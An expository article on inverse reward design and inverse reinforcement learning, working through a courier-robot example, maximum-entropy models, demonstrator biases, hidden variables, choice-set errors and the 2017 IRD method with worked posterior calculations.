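# Inverse reward design: inferring what a stated reward function leaves out

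## Stated rewards, demonstrations and the ways a variable can be missing

Inverse reward design is the problem of inferring what the designer of an artificial agent wanted from the reward function they wrote. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, or to each action it can take there, and the agent plans or learns behaviour that maximises the total. Designers rarely manage to include everything they care about in it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) describe this problem in recommender systems. Users' well-being is hard to measure, so engineers reward the system for clicks or viewing time instead, and at YouTube the emphasis on viewing time harmed user satisfaction.

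The stated reward, which many papers call the proxy reward, is the formula the designer wrote down. The true reward is the formula that would express what the designer wants, and the missing term is whatever the true reward contains that the stated reward omits. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues named the problem in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They proposed treating the stated reward as evidence about the true one, interpreted in light of the setting for which the designer wrote it.

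Suppose a courier robot carries parcels between two buildings. It can cross the courtyard between them, which always takes 4 minutes, or go round, which always takes 6. The stated reward is −1 per minute, so crossing scores −4 and going round scores −6, and a robot that maximizes the stated reward crosses every time. A human courier who knows the place made the same delivery ten times and went round in nine of them, but nobody has asked the courier why.

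### Decision processes and features

Such a task is usually described as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines an MDP with five parts. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as where the robot stands. An action is something the agent can do in that state. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action, and it depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The other two parts are a reward function and a discount factor, a number that makes later rewards count for less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drop the discount and fix the number of steps instead, which also suits the courier's short runs.

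A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory from someone who acts well, though perhaps not perfectly, according to the true reward. The training environment is the setting the designer wrote the stated reward for, and the test environment is the new setting in which the agent has to act.

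Most methods for the problem assume that the reward is linear in features. A feature is a measured property of a state or a trajectory, written φ, and each feature has a weight w that fixes how much it counts:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

Summing each feature along a trajectory ξ gives its feature counts, φ(ξ), and the reward of the whole trajectory is the weighted sum w·φ(ξ). Suppose the robot's software measures two features, minutes and courtyard crossings. A run through the courtyard has counts of 4 and 1, and a run around it has counts of 6 and 0. The stated reward puts a weight of −1 on minutes and 0 on crossings. A policy may produce different trajectories on different days, so for a policy we use the expected feature counts. For demonstrations, we use the average counts instead. The human courier's ten runs average 5.8 minutes and 0.1 crossings.

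### From behaviour to reward

Reinforcement learning uses a reward function to produce behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, looks for a reward function that explains a demonstrator's behaviour, given a set of demonstrations and the states, actions and transition function. Route choice is one of its natural uses. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application they know of, a Google Maps model that researchers fitted to 110 million trips. It improved the quality of route recommendations by 16 to 24 per cent.

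The difficulty is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstrations at all. One response is Bayesian. The analyst begins with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward before seeing the data, and asks how probable the demonstrations D would be if that candidate were the true one. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate after seeing the data, up to a constant:

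P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R)

Several quite different rewards can remain plausible under the posterior. This helps in finding a missing term, because it shows which weights the evidence has determined and which are still uncertain.

The factor P(D | R) requires an assumption about how people act when they have a given reward. Perfect choice is too strict. If the human courier always took the better route, ten runs that split nine to one could only come from a reward that scores the two routes exactly equal. The most common replacement is the maximum-entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008. It makes a trajectory's probability grow exponentially with its reward:

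P(ξ | w) = exp(β w·φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

Here Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ(ξ′)) over every trajectory ξ′ the agent could have taken, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The model gets its name because, of the many probability distributions over trajectories with the same average feature counts as the demonstrations, it uses the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most spread out, so as to assume nothing beyond those counts. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the formula with β equal to 1 and the procedure for fitting it. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the demonstrations' feature counts minus the expected counts under the current weights. The fitting procedure raises a feature's weight when the demonstrations contain more of it than expected, lowers the weight when they contain less, and stops when the demonstrated and expected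 counts match.

The number β (beta) measures how reliably the demonstrator picks what the true reward favours. In a comparison of two trajectories, Z(w) cancels, so the odds of the first against the second are exp(β × the difference in reward). If the rewards differ by 1, a demonstrator with a β of 0 chooses at random, one with a β of 1 picks the better trajectory about 73 per cent of the time, and one with a β of 5 picks it more than 99 per cent of the time. Only the product of β and the weights enters the formula, so a careful demonstrator with mild preferences can produce the same data as a careless one with strong preferences. The analyst therefore has to fix β, or the scale of the weights, by some other means. One baseline in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) sets a separate β for each demonstrator from a declared level of skill before fitting the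 reward.

The trajectory formula is exact only when the outcome of each action is certain. Rawat and Rust point out that when outcomes are random, the formula mixes the randomness of the world with the randomness of the demonstrator and so favours risky behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the choice of actions. The two versions are equivalent when outcomes are certain, as they are for the courier.

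The randomness in a demonstrator's choices can be interpreted in different ways, and the interpretation bears directly on missing variables. In Bayesian IRL, the randomness represents mistakes by a demonstrator who aims for the best action and sometimes misses. Dynamic discrete choice models in economics arrive at the same exponential form by assuming that the decision maker always takes the best action but sees part of the state that the analyst cannot, so the choices look erratic to the analyst. This equivalence requires the hidden circumstances to follow a particular probability distribution and to be drawn independently at each decision, so it doesn't cover circumstances that persist.

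Neither reading covers behaviour that is systematically wrong. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the Alignment Forum, simulate a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task, cares about it, and leaves it to the last day. After six days, a model that allows only for random noise assigns a very high probability to the person not caring. When the person finishes on the ninth day, the model explains the whole sequence as heavy noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it began. A second model, which also allows for a habit of overvaluing the present, avoids this error throughout. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the usual models of behaviour are perfect optimality, exponential noise and causal entropy, and that the real relation between human preferences and human behaviour is much more complex than any of them. When a missing term is inferred from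 demonstrations, a demonstrator's bad habit can therefore look like a preference that the designer forgot to write down.

### Two senses of "inverse reward design"

In the narrow sense, inverse reward design (IRD) is a 2017 method that takes a written reward function and the training environment and returns a posterior over true rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish it from IRL, which uses behaviour as evidence instead of a written reward function. No human performs the task for IRD. Its calculations use the trajectories an agent would follow in the training environment if it pursued the stated reward. In IRD, β describes the reliability of the designer, whereas in IRL it describes that of the demonstrator.

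The wider sense of the problem is nearly as old as the narrow one. In the NIPS reviews of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), one reviewer describes an agent that observes an incomplete reward function and a set of trajectories. Another describes the narrow task, with a reward function from one environment and no trajectories. For the courier robot, the evidence in the narrow problem is the rule "minus 1 per minute" and the map the designer had in mind. The wider problem adds the ten human runs, which are the only sign so far that something about the courtyard matters. From here on, "the problem" means the wider one, and IRD means only the 2017 method.

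### A feature with the wrong weight

Pan and colleagues sort faulty rewards by the designer's mistake. In a misweighting, the stated reward includes the right terms but gives them the wrong relative weights. In an ontological error, it uses a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time. In an error of scope, it measures the right thing over too small an area, such as congestion on highways but not on local streets. For someone trying to recover the missing term, the type of mistake matters less than whether the variable has a feature and, if it doesn't, whether the data contain any evidence of it.

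The most favourable case is a feature that is present but has the wrong weight. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) takes published reward functions for self-driving cars and calculates, where possible, the collision rate at which driving scores the same as safely refusing to move. Nine of the functions permit this calculation, and all nine in effect give collisions too little weight, since none requires safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. That driver's collision rate is a rough estimate, made by multiplying the age group's rate by 37 to account for alcohol. But even under the most cautious of the nine, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as that estimate and score no worse than if it had stayed parked.

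A weight of zero also belongs here if the feature is available. Pan and colleagues trained simulated policymakers for an epidemic on a reward that counted public health and the economy but left out political cost, which was part of the true reward. The more capable policies imposed restrictions before the public could see signs of infection, and did worse by the true reward. A wrong weight does not always do damage. Five of the nine faulty rewards they tested led to a drop in true reward, but a traffic reward with too small a penalty on acceleration did not. If the courier robot's software counts crossings but the designer gave them no weight, the missing term is a single unknown number attached to a known feature.

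### A variable with no feature

A variable may also be unrepresented, meaning that it affects the agent's sensor readings but has no feature of its own, so no choice of weights can refer to it directly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulate the harm in a grid world with dirt, grass, a target and, in the test environment only, lava. In one version, the designer forgets that lava might exist, trains a classifier on samples of the other three terrains, and attaches rewards to its output: +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Lava has its own pattern in the raw sensor readings, but the classifier has no class for it and labels every lava cell as one of the other three terrains. There is a fair chance that it labels at least one lava cell as target. That cell then earns the highest reward on the map, and a robot that takes the stated reward literally drives into the lava to collect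 it.

Whether lava is a problem of weights or of features depends on the design. In a simpler version of the experiment, the robot has a lava indicator, and only its weight is uncertain, because the training environment contained no lava on which to test it. Without an indicator, a method has to find the distinction in the raw readings before it can attach a weight. Even then, a linear reward may be unable to express it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that if the robot received terrain types as red, green and blue colour values, probably no linear combination of the three would represent the true reward well. The courtyard also becomes a missing feature if the software measures only minutes. The camera still shows the paving and the people on it, but the reward has no feature to penalise.

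### A variable the record lacks

The hardest case is when the demonstrator saw and acted on a variable that is missing from the data. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical hospital. The quarter of patients with low blood pressure do best on treatment A, and the rest do best on treatment B. The doctors measure blood pressure and always choose correctly, but nobody enters the measurement in the dataset. Ordinary IRL run on that dataset may well infer that B has the higher reward and that a quarter of the doctors act badly. A treatment policy built on that reward would give B to everyone, including the patients who need A.

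Benac and colleagues split the state into a part that the dataset records and a part that it does not. Two patients can match in the recorded part but differ in the unrecorded part, and the doctors then rightly treat them differently. A policy that depends only on the recorded part must treat them alike, so it cannot match both decisions, and computing new features from the record will not help. In ordinary partial observation, by contrast, neither the demonstrator nor the analyst sees the missing information. The analyst can also know something that the demonstrator does not. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An analyst who assumes that this person knew the opening hours will infer that they like walking and miss that they wanted a drink.

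One cannot tell from the dataset whether the doctors were careless or a variable is hidden, so the better explanation depends on whether one has more confidence in the doctors or in the data collection. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are right. The courier's tenth run raises the same doubt. It may have been a slip, or the courier may look through the gate each time and cross only when the courtyard is empty. The log would be the same in either case because it records only routes and times.

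## Checking whether the stated reward leaves something out

Before estimating a penalty for crossing the courtyard, an analyst should have some reason to think the stated reward omits one. The stated reward favours crossing by 2 points, yet the human courier crossed only once in ten runs. To judge whether this disagreement calls for an extra term, the analyst can compare how probable the ten runs would be if the courier cared only about minutes with how probable they would be if the courier also minded crossing the courtyard.

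### The likelihood comparison

Take the stated reward alone first, with β equal to 1. Under the maximum-entropy model, the probability of going round is

exp(−6) / (exp(−4) + exp(−6)) = 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12

and the probability of crossing is 0.88. If the runs are independent, the log as a whole has a probability of 0.12⁹ × 0.88, or roughly 4 in a billion.

If each crossing carries a penalty c, crossing scores −4 − c and going round still scores −6, so the odds of going round are exp(c − 2). The likelihood is highest when these odds match the observed 9 to 1, which happens at c = 2 + ln 9 ≈ 4.2. The courier behaves as if a crossing were as bad as 4.2 extra minutes. With that penalty, the probability of the log rises to 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039, about nine million times its probability under the stated reward alone.

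The ratio slightly overstates the evidence for the missing term, because the analyst chose c after seeing the data. Setting c to zero gives the model without the term, so the model with an adjustable c can never fit worse. A Bayesian comparison corrects for this by averaging the likelihood over the possible values of c. With a uniform prior on c between 0 and 10 minutes, the average is about 0.011 and the ratio drops to 2.6 million. The detours are also weaker evidence if they weren't independent choices, for example if a fortnight of building work caused several of them.

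The result depends much more on the assumption about β. Suppose the analyst has no idea how reliable the courier is and lets β take any value from zero upwards. With the stated reward alone, no such value makes going round more probable than crossing, so the best fit is a β of zero, which means the courier takes either route with equal probability. The log then has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and adding the fitted courtyard cost makes it only 40 times as probable. Averaging over c as before reduces this factor to about 11.

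Ten more runs with the same split would square the 40 to about 1,600, so more of the same data can rule out a random courier. They would not determine the size of the missing term. With β free, the best-fitting cost is 2 + (ln 9)/β, which is 6.4 minutes if β is 0.5 and 2.4 minutes if β is 5. It always exceeds the 2 minutes the courier loses by going round.

### Other explanations of the gap

The comparison tests a reward function together with a model of the courier, so a poor fit may come from an error in the model. Suppose the courier cares only about time but wrongly believes that crossing takes 8.2 minutes, perhaps because there was a queue at the gate in the first week. With β at 1, the odds of going round are exp(8.2 − 6), again 9 to 1, and the fit is as good as that of the courtyard cost. Or suppose the porter had locked the gate on the nine days when the courier went round. The courier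 then had a choice only on the tenth day, and took the faster route. In that case, the stated reward fits the log about 23 times better than the fitted cost does.

| Explanation of the ten runs | β | Probability of going round | Probability of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reward alone | 1 | 0.12 | 0.000000004 |
| Stated reward alone, random courier | 0 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Stated reward plus a cost of 4.2 per crossing | 1 | 0.90 | 0.039 |
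| Stated reward, courier believes crossing takes 8.2 minutes | 1 | 0.90 | 0.039 |
| Stated reward, gate locked on nine days | 1 | 1 when locked, 0.12 when open | 0.88 |

The last explanation, that a gate was locked, needs independent evidence, such as the porter's key book, because anyone who has already seen the log could make up a locked gate to fit it.

Steinhardt and Evans sort such errors by what the analyst misunderstands: the demonstrator's actions, information or long-term plans. The locked gate is an error about actions, because an analyst who thinks people have an option that they lack may conclude that they strongly prefer to avoid it. Recordings add another difficulty, because someone has to decide what counts as an action. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, software that labels the blow as a choice is treating it as evidence of the pilot's values.

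Errors about information are at least as common. Someone who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each possibility implies a different preference. If a person keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them, an IRL algorithm could infer that they intend to reset passwords.

The procrastinator in Steinhardt and Evans's simulation shows how a bias creates a gap between the inferred reward and the real one. Each day the person can work, at a penalty of 1, or wait at no penalty. Finishing the task earns a reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. The algorithm is given the penalty for working and has to infer R. Waiting gains nothing, so a rational person would work on the first day or never. A model that explains departures from rationality only as random noise therefore treats each idle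 day as evidence that R is smaller than the penalty. A model that estimates R together with the amount of noise and the degree of hyperbolic discounting (overvaluing the present) avoids this error. A longer deadline would widen the difference between the two models' estimates, so here more data of the same kind can make the noise-only estimate worse.

Long-term plans are hard to detect for a different reason. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 actions. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but a few small mistakes about how the plan works would drop it below 99, and choosing the more accurate model would give the wrong reward. The error shows only when circumstances change, for example if the person is offered a shortcut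 to the goal and the first model predicts that they will ignore it.

One could object that a correct account of the goal would also predict details, such as what a student reads and in what order, and so score better. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but point out that in language modelling, simple models of word sequences had beaten models built on grammatical trees, although linguistic theory favoured the trees. They also doubt that the right records exist. Most data are short snapshots of many people, and the long histories held by online services are systematically incomplete. They show a student reading course notes but seldom the exam or internship the reading was for.

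A model can make good predictions and still infer the wrong values for things nobody observes. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* gives the example of an economist who uses purchases to infer how much consumers value different drinks. Buyers prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data do not include temperature. The fitted model may attribute the preference to another variable that varies with the weather, or it may move all the drinks' values closer together so that noise can account for the switching. Either version can predict purchases well, but both get the consumers' preferences wrong.

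Steinhardt proposes requiring a model to predict well in many different situations, including ones that have not occurred. If the detour took 12 minutes instead of 6, the courtyard penalty of 4.2 would imply going round about 2 per cent of the time, whereas a courier with a fixed habit would go round as often as before. The false belief about crossing times would also imply 2 per cent, so this test cannot distinguish it from the courtyard penalty. Steinhardt concedes that it is unclear how to train a model on unobserved situations.

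### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the ambiguity need not disappear however many situations the analyst observes. They assume the analyst knows the person's complete policy in a known environment, so further observation would add nothing. The analyst's task is to split this policy into a reward function and a planner. The planner, which includes all the person's biases and limitations, is whatever turns their reward function into behaviour.

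If there are no limits on the planner, every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a planner could ignore the reward and always return that policy. In a less artificial case from the courier example, β may be negative, and a value of −1.1 describes someone who tries to waste time. The probability of going round is then 0.90 under the stated reward alone, so going round is no longer evidence of a penalty for crossing the courtyard.

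Such explanations look contrived, and a preference for simple explanations ought to remove them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and find that this preference favours the contrived ones. Three of them fit any policy:

- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that always returns the observed policy;
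- a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the best immediate reward;
- the negative of that second reward, with a planner that takes the worst.

Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy. These three explanations contain hardly anything more, so they are close to the minimum length. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back also adds almost nothing to an explanation's length. So for any plausible account of what someone wants, there is another of nearly the same length in which they want the exact opposite and do as badly as possible at getting it.

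Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the contrived explanations are short, given a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that the realistic explanation is longer, and support this with informal arguments. A description of a realistic planner has to include the size of every bias. For instance, it must include the fact that irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. The obvious fixes do not work. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, the contrived explanations still have low complexity. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three contrived explanations above, but a combination of two of them, each covering some of the states, can satisfy the rule.

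The ambiguity is dangerous because it concerns the reward that an agent will maximise. If every reward remains possible, then whatever the agent does, its loss under some reward will be at least half the maximum possible. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs normative assumptions that observation cannot supply. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what roughly sensible behaviour looks like. People make such assumptions all the time when they judge one another, and they often agree. For example, assuming that couriers do not try to waste time is enough to rule out the β of −1.1, but it does not rule out the mistaken belief or the locked gate.

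The process that produces the behaviour is also evidence. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who calls in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by losing. An algorithm for the first motive calls because it estimates from the cards that she will probably win, while one for the second calls because it judges from Bob's confident manner that she will probably lose. Reading the algorithm distinguishes the two motives when the action cannot, provided that its variables mean what their names suggest, but nobody has the code for a human brain.

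### Calibrating the demonstrator

A more practical reply is to watch the demonstrator in tasks where the reward is already known. Suppose the courier makes 50 deliveries between buildings with no courtyard, choosing between two routes that differ only in that one is 2 minutes shorter, and takes the shorter route 44 times. Those choices give an estimate of β very close to 1. If the courier chooses in the same way at the courtyard, randomness fails as an explanation and the ratio of nine million still holds.

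In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried a general version of this, in which the algorithm learns the whole planner instead of a single number. They simulated twelve demonstrators on random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Six had no noise: an optimal planner, two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, one that planned only a few steps ahead, and two that misjudged the chance of slipping off course. The other six were noisy versions of these. For each demonstrator, the researchers trained a neural network that imitates planning on 7,000 policies with known rewards. They then held the network fixed and adjusted the reward on 1,000 further grids until the network's output matched the demonstrator's policy.

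The score for an inferred reward was the amount of true reward collected by planning with it, as a percentage of the maximum. The learned planner averaged 89.5 per cent. The same network averaged 67.0 per cent when trained to imitate an optimal demonstrator and 79.7 per cent when trained to imitate a noisily rational one. A version without known rewards, which started from the optimal planner and then adjusted the planner and reward together, reached 86.4 per cent.

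When Shah and colleagues removed the optimal planner as a starting point, the score fell to 2.6 per cent, and the model learned almost nothing about the reward. Yet on new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started from the optimal planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows for such a result, and here it occurred in an ordinary training run.

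Learning the planner makes inference less accurate because the network plans only approximately. When the demonstrator was optimal, inference recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward with an exact model of that demonstrator and 86.9 per cent with the learned planner. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. However, their results favour learning when the demonstrators are noisy. The exact model of an optimal planner scored 8.7 per cent on the simplest noisy demonstrator, and it averaged 71.9 per cent over all twelve demonstrators, against 89.5 per cent for the learned planner. All the demonstrators were simulated, and the method assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have special habits for particular tasks. The courier's 50 calibration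 runs would not reveal a false belief about the courtyard.

*Supervised Reward Inference*, by Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), trains a network to predict reward directly from behaviour, without a planner. Each training task comes with a set of recorded trajectories and a separate set of states labelled with their true rewards. The network compresses the trajectories into a summary of the task, combines the summary with a state, and predicts that state's reward. Training minimises the squared error.

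With enough data, the predictions approach the average of the posterior over rewards given the behaviour. That average is enough for choosing a policy, because a policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so the best policy for the average reward is also the best on average over the posterior. The theorem requires a network that can represent the posterior average, training that finds the true minimum of the error, and labelled states from every part of the environment. Above all, behaviour at the time of use must come from the same distribution as in training, so the demonstrator's biases must stay the same, though no one has to describe them.

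Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot-arm tasks, with 1,280 training tasks, 100 demonstrations of each and 10,000 labelled states per task. They scored the arm by how much of the initial distance to the goal it closed. In one experiment the task was to pick up an object and move it to a destination, but the demonstrations only reached towards the destination and never touched the object. Training on the inferred rewards gave a score of 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the true reward, while methods that imitate the demonstrations scored zero or less. Consistent errors, such as always reaching for the wrong place in a predictable way, did little harm, but largely random movement did much more because it destroys information about the goal.

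The method matched or beat the learned planner for every demonstrator on Shah and colleagues' grid benchmark. Its weakness is that it needs many labels. When demonstrations circled the wrong spot, the pick-and-place score fell from 0.78 to 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task. When the labels didn't cover regions that the arm later explored, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks there, which the arm could exploit.

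The labels are also a problem for anyone looking for a missing term, because they come from reward functions that somebody regards as complete. In these experiments a simulator supplied the labels, so they were correct by construction. Outside a simulator, if every labelled delivery task leaves out the courtyard, a network trained on those tasks has no examples from which to learn that crossing it should be penalized.

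### Options the demonstrator did not have

Calibration does not help with the locked gate either, because the error there is about which options the courier had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) study this error on its own in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The denominator of the exponential model, Z(w), is a sum over the available options, so adding an option the person never had changes the likelihood of every candidate reward.

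Freedman and colleagues ran experiments in four grid worlds with lava, a goal and a penalty for each step. A simulated person chose the best route from one set of options, and the learner interpreted the choice as if it came from a different set. They measured regret, the true reward lost compared with a learner that knew the right set. Median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch, and average regret stayed within 0.04 of zero when both sets included the best route overall. When only the learner's set included that route, average regret was 0.23 if the learner's set also contained all of the person's options, and 2.06 if the two sets only partly overlapped. Regret reached 24.7 in one of the partly overlapping cases.

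The worst cases occur when the person has only bad routes available and picks the least bad, but every other route in the learner's set is better. The chosen route is then the longest in that set and has the most lava, so the learner infers that the person likes long routes and lava, giving the missing term the wrong sign.

A small misunderstanding can mislead the learner. In a fifth grid world, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since people tend to take "goal" to mean "end". The learner also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and it treated the person as having rejected that route, which led to a regret of 0.67.

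Freedman and colleagues also prove that under some conditions the mismatch does no harm on average. If the person would make the same choice from either set, and each pairing of sets is as likely as its reverse, then swapping the two sets turns every loss into an equal gain. They suggest giving the learner a generous set of options, because this makes the worst kind of mismatch less likely. But they drew most of the sets at random, and they acknowledge that real people's options do not arise that way. Following this advice can also mislead an analyst who is checking whether a term is missing. If the porter locked the gate on nine of the ten days, but the analyst lists the crossing as an option on all ten, the analyst will wrongly infer that the courier's reward includes a penalty for crossing the courtyard.

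## Inferring the true reward from the stated reward and the setting it was written for

Like the courier's log, the designer's choice of the rule "minus 1 per minute" is evidence about the courtyard. As with the courier's choice of route, what we can infer from it depends on which other rules the designer could have written and what each would have made the robot do in the place the designer had in mind. IRD uses this evidence to calculate a probability for every candidate true reward, without any demonstrations.

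### The designer's problem

IRD starts from the reward design problem, which Singh, Lewis and Barto formulated around 2010. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give it four parts: a true reward, a world model (an MDP without its reward function), a set of reward functions the designer could write, and an agent model, which gives the behaviour each reward function would produce in that world. The designer's task is to pick the reward function that leads the agent to earn the most true reward. *RDA* (2026) restates the problem for systems that design rewards automatically. In this version, the goal is given as an instruction, such as a text or a video, and a score function measures how well the trained agent's behaviour matches the instruction.

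Singh and colleagues observed that the true reward may not be the best one to give a limited agent. For instance, a robot that plans only three steps ahead may reach a distant goal more often if it is rewarded for each step closer. In IRD, the limited party is the designer, who knows what they want, at least implicitly, but may make mistakes when turning it into a formula.

In the inverse problem, the analyst knows the stated reward, the world model, the alternatives and the agent model, and has to infer the true reward from a set of candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. In models of this kind of understanding, the listener works out what the speaker probably meant by assuming that the speaker chose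 words for someone who takes everything literally. In IRD, the designer is the speaker, and the literal listener is a robot that maximises whatever reward function it receives.

There are two reasons to study written rewards even when people could give demonstrations instead. First, some demonstrations already amount, in practice, to a reward function that changes over time. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm with seven joints. No one can operate its motors directly, so a human demonstrator marks a series of points and a controller moves the arm from one to the next. Second, a written reward spares people the work of finding a good policy, since they describe the incentives and the robot does the planning.

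### The likelihood of a stated reward

IRD rests on one assumption: the better the behaviour a reward function produces in the training environment, as judged by the true reward, the more likely the designer is to write that function. Call the true weights w\* and the stated weights w̃. A robot that pursues w̃ in the training environment M̃ produces certain expected feature counts, φ̃. By the true reward, this behaviour is worth w\*·φ̃, and the assumption becomes

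P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃)

Here β measures the designer's reliability. The stated weights enter the formula only through the behaviour they produce, so a designer is equally likely to write either of two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour, however different their weights.

Calculating φ̃ requires a model of the robot as well as of the designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the maximum-entropy model with a β of 1 for the robot, so φ̃ is an average over many trajectories, and they keep a separate β for the designer. The method does not need the maximum-entropy assumption, which one of their NIPS reviewers questioned because the analyst already has a reward function to work from. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) restates the method so that any planning or reinforcement learning algorithm can serve as the robot model. The analyst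 still needs to know what behaviour the designer could expect from each reward function.

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability of a candidate w:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

Z̃(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ̃(v)) dv

In the second line, v runs over all the reward functions the designer could have written, and φ̃(v) is the behaviour each would have produced. Dividing by Z̃(w) compares the behaviour the designer got with what they could have got by writing something else. Without this comparison, a candidate could be judged most probable merely because it rewards everything. If a candidate gives 10 extra points for every run, the numerator and every term in Z̃(w) grow by a factor of exp(10β), so the bonus cancels. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that adding the same amounts to the feature counts of every trajectory leaves the posterior unchanged.

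In most Bayesian calculations, the analyst can ignore the normalizing constant because it is the same for every candidate. But Z̃(w) depends on the candidate, so the analyst has to calculate it. This requires solving a planning problem for each value of v to find out what the robot would do, and when weights can take any value, there are infinitely many such problems. Statisticians call this kind of likelihood doubly intractable. The posterior has another normalizing constant, a sum over candidate true rewards, but Mindermann and colleagues point out that calculating it requires no further planning.

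### A training map without lava

A small example shows what the posterior can and cannot determine. The training map has no lava and two routes to the target. One crosses 6 cells of dirt, and the other crosses 2 cells of dirt and 2 of grass. The true weight on dirt is known to be −1, but the true weight on grass may be −5 or −1, and the true weight on lava may be −10, 0 or +10. This makes six candidates, which start out equally probable. The designer could have written any of the six and wrote the one with −5 for grass and 0 for lava. To keep the arithmetic short, let β be 1 and assume the robot always takes the route with the higher stated reward.

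The dirt route is worth −6 under every candidate. The short cut is worth −12 if grass costs 5 and −4 if it costs 1. The three reward functions with −5 for grass send the robot along the dirt, and the other three send it over the grass. If grass truly costs 5, the probability that the designer writes this particular reward function is

exp(−6) / (3 exp(−6) + 3 exp(−12)) ≈ 0.33

If the true penalty for grass is 1, exp(−4) replaces exp(−12) and the probability falls to 0.04. The weight on lava appears in neither calculation because no route on this map touches lava. This gives the following posterior.

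| True weight on grass | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.893 |
| −1 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| Total | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |

The stated reward makes a high penalty for grass more than eight times as probable as a low one, but each of the three lava weights keeps its prior probability of one third, including the zero the designer wrote down. An analyst who takes the stated reward literally would read that zero as a decision that lava is harmless, whereas IRD treats it as a number the designer never had a reason to check.

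On the test map, the short cut consists of 2 cells of dirt and 1 of lava, and the long way round is still 6 cells of dirt. By the stated reward, the short cut scores −2, so the robot drives through the lava. A robot that maximises the average reward over the posterior makes the same choice, because the average of −10, 0 and +10 is zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine IRD with planning against the worst plausible reward, under which the short cut scores −12 and the robot goes round.

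The prior also matters more here than you would expect from the formula. Suppose the analyst assigns prior probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three lava weights because unfamiliar terrain is more often dangerous than valuable. The posterior is the same, the average lava weight is −6, and now even a robot that maximises average reward goes around the lava. When the training environment lacks a feature, all the information about its weight comes from the prior. A NIPS reviewer asked what to do about the prior, while granting that no answer would be universal, and the published paper leaves the question open.

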